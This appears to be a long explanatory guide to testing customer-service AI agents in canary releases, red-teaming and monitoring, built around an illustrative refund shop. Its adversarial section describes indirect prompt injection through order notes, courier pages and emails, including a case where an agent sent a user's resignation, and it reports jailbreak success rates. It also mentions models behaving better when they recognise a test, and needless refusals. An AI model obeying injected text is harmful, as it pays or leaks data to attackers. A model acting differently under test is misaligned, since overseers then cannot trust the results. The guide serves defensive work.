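Smaller companies may never have enough traffic to get an answer. Cresta's *how the best ai agents keep getting better* describes a brand with about 180 conversations a week that tested whether its agent should write in bullet points or prose. Only half the conversations were relevant, so the test needed about 2,200 in total, or roughly twelve weeks of traffic. Cresta, which sells customer-service agents, concludes that companies with so little traffic often learn more by reading transcripts and running simulations.

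### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The calculation above assumes that the shop checks the result only once, at the end. In practice, staff will check it every morning to avoid leaving a harmful version running for 33 days. But each check is another opportunity for a difference to appear significant by chance. If the two versions are identical and the shop tests at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks produce a false alarm about 19% of the time, and twenty do so about 25% of the time.

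The team can plan a few looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. For five evenly spaced looks, a standard correction is to count a difference as real only if its p-value is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The shop would then need up to 8,000 sessions per group instead of 6,500, but it could stop much earlier if the loss were large.

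A sequential test lets the team check as often as it likes. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian developed one at Netflix after seeing engineers repeatedly apply tests meant to be run once (*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, 2022). Their method draws a band around the measured distribution of a metric, such as the time a film takes to start. Unlike an ordinary 95% band, which has a 95% chance of containing the true distribution at one chosen moment, a sequential band has at least a 95% chance of containing it throughout the test. Checking early therefore can't raise the error rate above 5%.

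The price is a wider band. For n observations in one group and a permitted error rate α, its half-width is:

ordinary: √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

sequential: 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n)

With 6,500 observations and α = 0.05, the half-width is 1.7 percentage points for the fixed-sample interval and 3.4 for the sequential one. Because the half-width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the sequential interval needs roughly four times as much data to be as precise. Methods that track a single rate, or that check the data only a few planned times, need less extra data.

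Netflix wanted to track whole distributions because averages can hide harm. The mean start time may stay the same while the slowest starts get much slower, and people with poor connections are the most likely to leave. The shop has a similar reason to examine the distribution of its refunds, because the average refund might not change if the new version refuses more small claims and pays more large ones.

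In one Netflix canary, the test detected slower starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped some devices from playing anything. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes. Even with the same test, the refund shop would wait hours for a comparable result, because its 5% canary gets about 42 sessions an hour and Netflix receives events far faster.

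A sequential test also needs a rule for ending when nothing is wrong, because otherwise it could run forever. Netflix's engineers set in advance the largest difference they would tolerate, and the test stops once the whole band is within that limit.

### Errors too rare to appear

Some errors, such as revealing one customer's address to another, matter to the shop even if they barely affect the resolution rate. Suppose the canary completes n sessions without such an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n.

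The shop therefore needs 30,000 sessions without the error to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Collecting them takes 30 days at 5% of traffic and 150 days at 1%. A week at 5% covers 7,000 sessions, and an error that occurs in exactly 1 in 10,000 sessions would have a 50% chance of not appearing in that week. After full release, it would happen about twice a day.

A session counts as clean only if a person or a model has checked it. If staff read 300 traces and find no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 1%, however many other sessions the canary handled. If an LLM judge checks all 30,000 sessions and finds none, but catches only 80% of serious errors, the limit rises from 3 to 3.75 in 30,000.

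Published trials have the same limitation. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a support agent that the company T-Tech released to answer questions about its referral programme. Experts reviewed 722 segments of live conversations and found critical errors in 0.7%, or about five, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. That range is well below T-Tech's limit of 5%, but at the refund shop's volume it would mean 60 to 320 critical errors a day.

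Attacks are even harder to assess this way. Suppose one session in 50,000 comes from a fraudster with a trick that works on the new version. There is an 87% chance that a week-long canary at 5% of traffic will include no such session. If it does include one and the fraud succeeds, that session will probably make the canary's results look slightly better.

The 3/n rule also assumes that future sessions will resemble those in the canary. That is reasonable for customers who miscount the days since delivery, but a fraudster who finds a working trick will use it again and may tell others. One success in the canary month could become hundreds the next month, even if the agent doesn't change. A canary can run for a month without an alarm while the agent remains easy to defraud, so the shop has to look for such weaknesses by attacking the agent.

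### Conversations that outlast the test

Web engineers can often treat each request as separate, but a refund may take several messages and more than one conversation. If the shop assigned versions by message, the new version might ask for a photograph and the old one might receive it without the context for it. Assigning by session avoids that problem, and AWS's A/B testing tool for agents routes each session to one version or the other.

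However, a customer who comes back may then meet a different version. Suppose the new version wrongly refuses a refund and the customer tries again an hour later. If the old version pays, the shop records one failure and one success for a single refund request, and the customer's final outcome cannot be attributed to either version alone. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) instead assigned versions by customer in its support-agent trials. It also compared the groups' behaviour from before each trial, including traffic and how often customers needed staff, and found no material differences.

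In those trials the same staff served both groups, which kept the comparison fair but can hide harm. If the refund shop's new version passes far more cases to staff, customers in both groups will wait longer. Satisfaction will then fall in both groups, and the difference between them will look small. Google therefore advises teams to check absolute limits as well as the gap between canary and control.

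Two versions of an agent can affect each other through shared memory. On the first day, the new agent reads notes that the old one wrote, so the trial doesn't yet show how well it works with its own notes. After a rollback, the old agent reads the faulty version's notes, which might include a promise of a refund that the policy forbids. The shop should label each note with the version that wrote it, so that staff can find and correct the faulty version's notes.

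The trial also has to last long enough for harm to appear. Google's rule for slow data-processing systems is that a canary should run for at least as long as the system takes to finish one piece of work. For the shop, that could mean ten days if customers have to post the kettle back first. Some harm takes longer to appear, such as when a cardholder disputes a payment weeks later. The shop can't hold every release for that long, so it needs earlier signs of harm, such as customers contacting it again within two days. It can also keep following the canary customers after releasing the change to more people.

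Cursor uses a delayed measure to evaluate its coding agent. In a live A/B test, it gave one group's agent a tool that searches code by meaning, then measured how much of the agent's code stayed in users' projects. Cursor reports that retention rose by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. A measure taken when the agent finished would have missed some failures, because a user might accept code immediately and delete it the next day.

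### Actions that a rollback can't undo

A rollback changes which version handles the next session, but it can't retrieve a payment, unsend an email or take back an address disclosed to a stranger. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* therefore recommends that agents with consequential tools also have transaction controls and a procedure for compensating for mistakes. The shop could hold each canary refund for a day before sending it. A rollback could then include cancelling the pending refunds, but honest customers would have to wait longer for their money.

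Tool design can prevent some duplicate payments, such as those made when an agent repeats a request because the first reply was slow or unclear. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which describes agents at the digital bank Nubank, recommends making every action tool idempotent, meaning that repeating the same request has no further effect. The payment system would then pay the kettle refund only once, even if the agent requested it twice.

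In the self-modification paper's scheme, a canary can limit the agent's permissions, workload or scope as well as its share of traffic. Limiting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. T-Tech's referral agent is close to that case, since all seven of its tools are read-only. The refund agent moves money, so the shop could widen its permissions in stages, along with its share of traffic.

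| Stage | Sessions a day | Payments without staff approval | Most it could wrongly pay in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic | 200 | None | $0 |
| 5% of traffic | 1,000 | Up to $20 | $20,000 |
| 5% of traffic | 1,000 | Up to $100 | $100,000 |
| 25% of traffic | 5,000 | Up to $100 | $500,000 |
| All traffic | 20,000 | Up to $100 | $2,000,000 |

The last column shows the damage if every session ended in one wrong refund at the limit and staff rejected every wrong payment they saw. That won't happen, but the figure is an upper bound that doesn't depend on how well the agent behaves.

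However, widening the agent's permissions changes the combination being tested. While staff approve every payment, the outcomes reflect their judgement as well as the agent's. The shop should record each payment the agent requested before any correction, and should not count problem-free sessions from the approval stage as evidence about an agent that pays on its own. It should also avoid raising the payment limit and the traffic share on the same day, because that would make it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

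### What companies have found in live trials

Airbnb replaced its single-model support assistant with one in which a large model makes decisions and a smaller model writes replies. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a release that began with replayed requests, moved to a small canary, and then widened by region and language while the old system stayed available. Human reviewers examined the new system before the release widened. One development version passed checks on correctness and the use of sources but failed a check on risk, so Airbnb held it back.

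At the 5% stage, the rate at which users solved their problems themselves was 5.1 points higher on the new system (1,346 users) than on the old one (1,328 users). The 95% interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12, so Airbnb was right to treat the result as only a hint. In the full experiment, with about 139,000 sessions in each group, the gain was about 1.8 points. The canary estimate was almost three times as large, although the two results count users and sessions differently.

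The 5% stage did establish that the assistant offered to connect users to a person much less often, down from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%. Yet the share of cases that actually went to staff barely moved, from 8.56% to 8.20%. If Airbnb had used those offers to measure staff workload, it would have reported a saving that didn't exist. Even this experiment was too small to estimate error rates for the rarest safety problems, most of which arise in well under 0.1% of turns, so Airbnb monitors its handling of them instead.

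T-Tech ran two live trials. In the first, it assigned 19,118 customers over nine days to its existing scripted bot or one of four agents. The agent it chose and a simpler version of the same model both closed more than 82% of conversations without staff, but the simpler version made critical errors in 3.1% of reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9% for the chosen agent. The trial also revealed a failure of offline scoring. A judge had compared a third version with the chosen agent on how closely their answers followed staff templates, and the third version won 74.2% of the decided comparisons. In the live trial, it closed only 78.6% of conversations, compared with 84.4% for the chosen agent.

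The second trial compared the chosen agent with the old bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. About 100 conversations per group would be enough to detect a gain that large, so the extra traffic mainly made the estimate more precise. A closed conversation may only mean that the customer gave up, so Stoianov and colleagues also tracked repeat contacts. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours was 28.9% with the agent and 34.1% with the old bot, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. However, the old bot was a weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that the next change to the agent will help.

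Nubank released each of ten versions of its card-delivery agent to 1% of traffic before expanding the release. The final version scored 37 points higher than an early one on a customer-satisfaction measure, and the share of customers who didn't need staff rose by 29 points. Four other agents also improved satisfaction, by 4.5 to 40 points. For one of them, which explains the bank's products, the share of cases resolved without staff fell by 1.5 points. Nubank attributes the drop to temporary failures in requests to the language model. A mock environment could easily miss such faults because they depend on the live service.

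Most changes don't produce such gains. The team behind Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, tests even one-character changes to its prompt and considers a success rate of 20 to 30% healthy, according to The Experimentation Edge, a podcast on live testing. Giving Fin more of the conversation history made it more helpful but also more likely to make false promises. Correcting the prompt removed the false promises and kept most of the benefit.

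### Customers who did not choose to take part

Customers in a canary release usually don't know that they are in one. The best defence of this is that the company would otherwise give the untried version to everyone. Random assignment also prevents the company from picking the customers least likely to complain.

That defence is weaker for experiments that mainly serve the company. HappyRobot's *How A/B tests compound agent intelligence* describes a test of three agent voices to see which persuaded the most customers to accept an upgrade. The existing voice succeeded with 13.01% of customers, and the others with 15.68% and 12.09%. The company learned which voice sold more, but not whether customers were glad they had bought the upgrade. Fin's team slowed its agent's replies and found that positive feedback rose, perhaps because a short delay made the agent seem to be working. The inconvenience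 to each customer was small, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to wait.

Companies describe how they protect customers' data in more detail than whether customers consented to the trials. Airbnb removes identifying details from the data it uses for training and monitoring, and leaves out users who have opted out. Zhao and colleagues don't mention users agreeing to the experiment itself, but users could ask for a person at any point, and some sensitive topics always went to staff. Nubank keeps its agents' actions on credit and debt within existing processes that customers can contest.

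The refund shop could tell customers that it tests new versions of its agent and let them opt out. The comparison would still be fair among those who stayed, but the results might not apply to those who opted out. Whatever the shop tells customers, the same refund policy applies to both groups. If the shop withdraws a version for wrongly refusing refunds, staff should reopen all of that version's refusals and pay what customers are owed without waiting for complaints.

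## What does adversarial testing reveal, and what does it leave unknown?

A canary release is unlikely to catch a trick that only a few fraudsters know. Red-teamers look for such tricks on purpose, working in a sealed copy of the shop. (All figures for the shop in this section are illustrative.)

### Planning an attack on the refund agent

Adversarial testing starts with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists seven kinds of attacker, from ordinary users to insiders, and three of them matter most to the shop.

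| Attacker | Access | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest customer | Writes to the agent and reads its replies | One refund that the policy forbids |
| Fraudster with many accounts | Tries repeatedly and learns from each refusal | Many refunds of up to $100 |
| Outsider who never contacts the agent | Writes text that the agent will read later | Money, or another customer's address |

Next the shop lists every place where other people's text reaches the agent. Customers send messages and photographs. The order record includes the buyer's delivery instructions, and the courier's tracking page includes notes by the courier's staff. The agent may also read its own notes from earlier conversations, which can repeat what an attacker told it. Any of this material can carry an indirect prompt injection, and the agent may mistake the hidden instructions for ones it should follow.

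Natanzi and Tang distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. An agent that refunds the wrong person may not break any general safety policy, so the shop can learn little about its own risk from a model's record of refusing dangerous requests.

The shop also has to define harm, which could include any payment the policy forbids, any payment to the wrong person, and any disclosure of another customer's details. If a customer sends a convincing fake photograph of a cracked kettle and the policy says to pay, an agent that pays has followed the policy, and the shop may need a better one. Testers should separately record harmful requests that another safeguard stopped, such as a $400 payment the payment system rejected.

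Finally, the shop decides how many attacks to try. It might write 40 scenarios, each combining an attacker, an entry point and a harm, and allow 100 attempts at each, for 4,000 in all. It should report these numbers with the results, because finding nothing in 4,000 attempts is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in 40.

### People, programs and adaptive attacks

Human testers can invent a story, notice an odd reply and change their approach, while programs can make thousands of attempts overnight. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated method with two steps. First, a language model reads the list of the agent's tools and writes test cases that cover specific harms and different ways to cause each one. A second model then rewrites the cases that failed, using the trace of what the agent did. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so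 a company that rents its model could use it.

An adaptive test uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, built a system in which one model writes tests, a second is the target and a third judges the result. The system tries each category of risk once, then spends much of its remaining budget on categories that have produced failures. To choose a category r, it draws a random number for each from this distribution and takes the highest:

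θ<sub>r</sub> ~ Beta(f<sub>r</sub> + 1, n<sub>r</sub> − f<sub>r</sub> + 1)

Here n<sub>r</sub> is the number of tests so far in the category and f<sub>r</sub> is the number of failures. A category with 3 failures in 10 tests gets draws that average 33%, and one with no failures in 10 gets draws that average 8%. An untested category's draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so the system will still select it at times.

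In one run of 99 tests, the initial scan of 12 tests found no weaknesses, so a team that stopped there would have reported a clean result. The thirteenth test found a weakness. Of the 87 tests after the scan, the system aimed 58 at the two weakest categories.

### Why a list of old attacks overstates safety

A fixed list of attacks is easy to rerun, but the people who built the defence have often seen the list or trained the model on it. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack.

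Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original reports. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack most likely to work and used plenty of computing power to improve it through repeated trials. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which trained the model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of a standard list of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

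These attackers had advantages that many fraudsters lack. Against some filters, for example, they could see how suspicious the filter rated each attempt. Nasr and colleagues didn't measure how much effort an attack takes, and they accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results show that the published scores were poor evidence of security, but not that the defences are useless.

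On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. However, this compares one program with a competition of more than 500 people. Automated attackers have improved since, but teams that can afford both methods still have good reason to use them.

CART also found more failures than fixed tests, though its results depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept Kimi K2.6 as the target while seven models took turns as test writer and judge. Replaying a fixed list of tests gave failure rates from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the judge, while the adaptive tests gave rates from 8.1% to 77.0%. The average adaptive rate was 57.8% when GPT-5.5 wrote the tests and 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them.

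These percentages differ even though the target was the same throughout, so they don't describe the target alone. CART also counts invented facts and needless refusals as failures, and it is designed to return to weak spots. Its rates therefore show how much each search found and can't be used to estimate how often Kimi K2.6 fails in ordinary use.

Some of the benefit of adaptive testing may come from trying more than once. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models on 215 scenarios involving 24 business services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. A language model acted as the attacker, writing new injected text for each run, and had up to five attempts. In a smaller comparison, allowing retries raised the attacker's success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting the attacker learn from its failures added another 8.3 points, but the 95% interval ran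 from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21.

In the full test, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. These figures are high partly because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those where an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly worked. They also counted partial successes, so the ranking of the models is more informative than the percentages.

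### Three ways to count success

"Attack success rate" can mean several things. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked. The rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The rate after k attempts is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is pass@k from the attacker's side. If an agent resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once.

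Real attempts aren't independent, and scenarios aren't equally hard. Suppose 1% of attacks on the refund agent succeed overall. If all 40 scenarios have the same 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts at each would break about 25 of them. If instead four scenarios have a 10% chance and the other 36 are secure, 100 attempts at each would break only those four, and the shop could concentrate its repairs on them.

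Measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates were lower probably because some scenarios resisted however often the attacker tried. Learning raises the success rate, because an attacker who finds a promising approach can make each later attempt more likely to work.

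### What public competitions found

Gray Swan has also run large public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. The 44 scenarios resembled real deployments and used simulated tools. In one, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

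That is about 3.4% of attempts. The paper gives an average of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. Measured per session, direct attacks in the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect injections 27.1%. A shop that tested only what customers type would therefore miss the type of attack that succeeded more often.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke between 20% and 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the results show how well successful attacks can be reused but provide little evidence of how easily a newcomer could invent one.

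A later competition focused on indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

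Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. But the rates are too low for the refund shop, because the concealment rule excludes harmful actions that the agent didn't hide, and a wrongful payment costs the shop the same either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but hid it in only about half of these.

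A successful attack can also work in other scenarios and on other models. One participant's template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If the shop changes its model, it should therefore test the new model with attacks that worked on the old one, and then look for new attacks.

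### Developers' tests of browser agents

Browser agents are especially exposed to indirect injection because they read pages and emails that anyone can write, and they can act through the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to attack the company's browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection and receives a simulation of how the agent would respond, including reasoning that outsiders can't see. It can revise the injection several times before its final attempt.

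In one attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker, a malicious email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The attacker also found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and strengthened other safeguards, but it gave no success rates from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how much the changes helped. The company said prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

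Anthropic publishes attack success rates for its browser agent. In August 2025, its safeguards reduced the rate from 23.6% to 11.2% when the agent acted without asking the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". In November, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic said even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk.

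Opus 4.5 has therefore received very different scores, depending on the attackers and on what the testers counted.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, Dziemian and colleagues | All attempts | 0.5% |
| Same competition | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Reruns of successful attacks from that competition | Attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
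| Gray Swan test, The Decoder | Success with one strong attempt | 4.7% |
| Same test | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser test, Anthropic | Attempts against the model alone | 8.0% |
| Same test | Attempts with improved safeguards | 1.4% |

Comparing companies is harder still. In early 2026, VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 didn't give success rates for each kind of agent or show how those rates changed with repeated attempts. Google described improvements in Gemini 3 over earlier models but gave no absolute rates of this kind.

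Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026). On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

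This is substantial progress, but zero successes in 129 scenarios would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks. Testers chose the scenarios, so the true rate could be higher. The refund agent also has its own tools and instructions and reads different material, so the shop still has to attack its own agent even if it starts with a more resistant model.

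### From success rate to frequency of harm

A single confirmed attack proves that an agent has a weakness, but testers who find none haven't proved that it is safe, because the next tester might try something new. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested than it would in real use. Nasr and colleagues argue that because a security test can't prove a defence secure, failing to break the defence is convincing only if the testers tried hard.

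Nor does an attack success rate show how often customers or the shop will suffer harm. That also depends on how many people attack:

expected successful attacks per day = attack attempts per day × success rate per attempt

If the success rate is 1% and the shop faces two attempts a day, it should expect one successful attack every 50 days. At 500 attempts a day, it should expect five a day, though the agent is no weaker. The success rate in this calculation must also reflect the attacks real people use, which may be cruder than the red team's or include a trick the red team never found.

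If word of a working trick spreads, the number of attempts and the success rate can jump. The shop can estimate current attempts from its fraud records, but it will miss frauds that nobody noticed. It can more reliably limit the damage, for instance by capping the total the agent may refund to one customer in a month.

### Turning an attack into a regression test

Suppose a tester finds that text in the delivery instructions can make the agent refund the same kettle twice. An employee saves the order, the text, where it enters and the agent's version. The grader checks the mock ledger and fails the run if more than $40 leaves the account. The employee then confirms that the attack still makes the old version fail, because otherwise a pass after the repair wouldn't show that the repair worked.

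A single failed attempt doesn't show that an agent can resist an attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time and the shop tries it once after a repair that changed nothing, there is a 50% chance that the problem will appear fixed. With five independent runs, that chance falls to about 3%.

The shop also needs variants of the attack, since a repair may block only the original wording. Testers can rephrase the attack, translate it, spread it over several messages or put it in the courier's notes. They should give some variants to the engineers who write the repair and keep the rest private. If the agent resists the variants the engineers saw but not the private ones, the repair is too narrow. Once engineers have used a private variant to improve the agent, testers have to replace it.

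Benchmark makers take similar precautions. Dingeto and Leeney keep their scenarios private and return only overall scores, so the scenarios don't end up in training data. Dziemian and colleagues published some attacks on one open model but shared the full set only with government institutes in the UK and the US.

The best fix may be outside the model. A payment system that blocks a second refund for the same item stops this attack however it is worded, and also prevents accidental repeats. Precise requests from users help too. In AgentRedBench, two of the five kinds of attack almost never worked on any model because the user had stated exactly what the agent could change.

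After any repair, testers should attack the new defence directly. Dingeto and Leeney, who work for the software company StackOne, built a filter that checks what an agent's tools return before the agent reads it. Across three models, the filter cut the attacks' success rate from 86–88% to 10–11%. But the test reused attacks that had worked without the filter, and nobody adapted them to get past it, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against someone trying to defeat it.

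### What defences cost honest customers

An agent that refuses every refund prevents refund fraud but is useless to customers who are owed one. The shop therefore has to test each defence on honest requests as well as attacks. Some of the honest requests should resemble attacks, such as one from a customer who says staff have already promised a refund, where a note in the order record confirms the promise.

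AgentRedBench's combined score gives credit only if the attack fails and the agent completes the user's legitimate task. CART counts needless refusal as a failure in its own right. Stronger defences against attacks don't always reduce needless refusals. Anthropic reported that, in tests of computer-security coding, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

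Filters cause false alarms too. StackOne's filter flagged none of 110 harmless tool results, while a rival flagged 13.6%. With a sample of only 110, the true rate for StackOne's filter could still be as high as 2.7%. If the refund agent read one harmless tool result per session, false alarms would interrupt 540 sessions a day at a 2.7% rate and 2,720 at 13.6%.

Even a low false-positive rate can affect many more honest customers than attackers. Suppose 20 of the shop's 20,000 daily sessions are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of honest sessions. It would stop 18 attacks and flag about 200 honest customers, so about eleven of every twelve people it flagged would be honest. If the filter refused everyone it flagged, the shop would turn away about 200 honest customers a day to prevent at most $1,800 in wrongful refunds.

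Sending flagged sessions to staff would be fairer, but customers would have to wait and staff would have more work. Anthropic's browser agent instead asks the user to confirm risky actions such as purchases. This protects a user whose agent has read a malicious page, but it wouldn't protect the shop from a dishonest customer, who would confirm the refund. A member of staff or a rule in the payment system has to check that refund.

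## How is an agent watched after full release?

After full release, all 20,000 of the refund shop's daily sessions go to the new version, so no control group remains. (All figures for the shop in this section are illustrative.) Staff can only compare the agent with its own past behavior, the shop's policy and customers' reports.

### What to record

Monitoring starts with the trace of each session, including how long each tool took to respond. The shop should attach some facts that the conversation itself may not contain:

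- the version, including the model, prompt, tools and permissions;
- any approval by staff, with the payment the agent first requested and the one they allowed;
- the cost of the model and the tools;
- corrections, such as a customer who writes "No, the other order" or an employee who later reverses a refusal.

Without this detail, a team may know that its agent fails but not what to fix. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Teams collected evaluation data but often couldn't tell whether the prompt, the model or the retrieval step (which fetches documents for the model to read) had caused a failure. Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the limit is 14 days when it is 30. If the trace includes the policy text the agent fetched, an engineer can see whether the text was out of date or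 the model misread it.

Companies often keep the records of a single session in different places. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists scattered logs among the obstacles that experts described at NIST workshops. The shop's messages, payments and courier records may be in three systems, so every session needs one identifier that appears in all of them.

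### System measures, live graders and user reports

System measures include response times, failed tool calls, cost per session, total refunds and the share of sessions that go to staff. They cover every session and can reveal a fault within minutes. The software company Red Hat gives the example of an agent that created 43 duplicate tickets because it kept retrying a request that had succeeded but whose reply had timed out. An alert on the third identical request would have caught this early. Response times and error counts would have looked normal in another of its examples, where an agent told a customer that the refund period was 90 days instead of 30 and the company had to honour a $280 return.

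Graders can catch that kind of mistake if they are given the policy. Code can compare every payment with the order value and the $100 limit, while an LLM judge reads a sample of conversations for wrong statements and unfair refusals. *AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar on hamel.dev, suggests a similar split, with cheap checks on every trace and an expensive judge on a nightly sample. These graders usually run after the session, so they measure harm without preventing it. A check that can block a payment must be fast and must rarely stop a valid one.

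*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 agent projects in depth and found that every team with an LLM judge also used human reviewers. In the setup it describes, the judge rates its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is necessary because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

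User reports cover things that no grader was built to look for, but satisfaction is a poor measure of success. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students to report on their ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, including what they had wanted and whether they got it. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet the students did not achieve their goal in 23.1% of conversations. A thumbs-up button records satisfaction but not whether the user achieved their goal. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, so a long session may be a sign of failure.

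The students chose which conversations to submit, so 23.1% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails. Ojewale and colleagues also counted only the failures that students noticed. Similarly, a customer who believes the refund agent's wrong explanation of the policy would report a success.

### Which traces to read

Staff can't read 20,000 traces a day, so what they can learn depends on how they choose which ones to read. To measure how often the agent wrongly refuses a refund, they need a random sample, in which every session has the same chance of selection. Reading only complaints would greatly overstate the rate, and reading only highly rated sessions would understate it.

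A random sample is a slow way to find rare failures, though. If one session in 1,000 contains a serious error, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. To find examples, staff have to look where errors are likely, such as in sessions that are unusually long, contain repeated tool calls, were flagged by a judge or drew negative feedback. Each of these signals has blind spots, as the hamel.dev guide points out. A session can be long for harmless reasons, flagged sessions over-represent the problems a judge can already detect, and feedback misses whatever users don't report. The guide therefore recommends including some random traces in every batch.

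Staff can still estimate the overall rate from a mixed batch if they reweight it. Suppose a simple rule flags 1,000 of the day's sessions as suspicious and leaves 19,000 unflagged. Staff read 200 traces chosen at random from each group, and find 40 bad ones among the flagged sessions and 4 among the rest. Dividing 44 by 400 gives 11%, which is far too high because half of the traces came from a group that makes up only 5% of traffic. Each trace should instead count for the number of sessions it represents:

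estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ b<sub>g</sub> × (N<sub>g</sub> / n<sub>g</sub>)

Here N is the total number of sessions, N<sub>g</sub> is the number in group g, n<sub>g</sub> is the number of traces staff read from that group, and b<sub>g</sub> is the number of those that were bad. Each flagged trace they read represents 1,000/200 = 5 sessions, and each unflagged one represents 19,000/200 = 95. The estimate is (40 × 5 + 4 × 95) / 20,000, or 2.9%.

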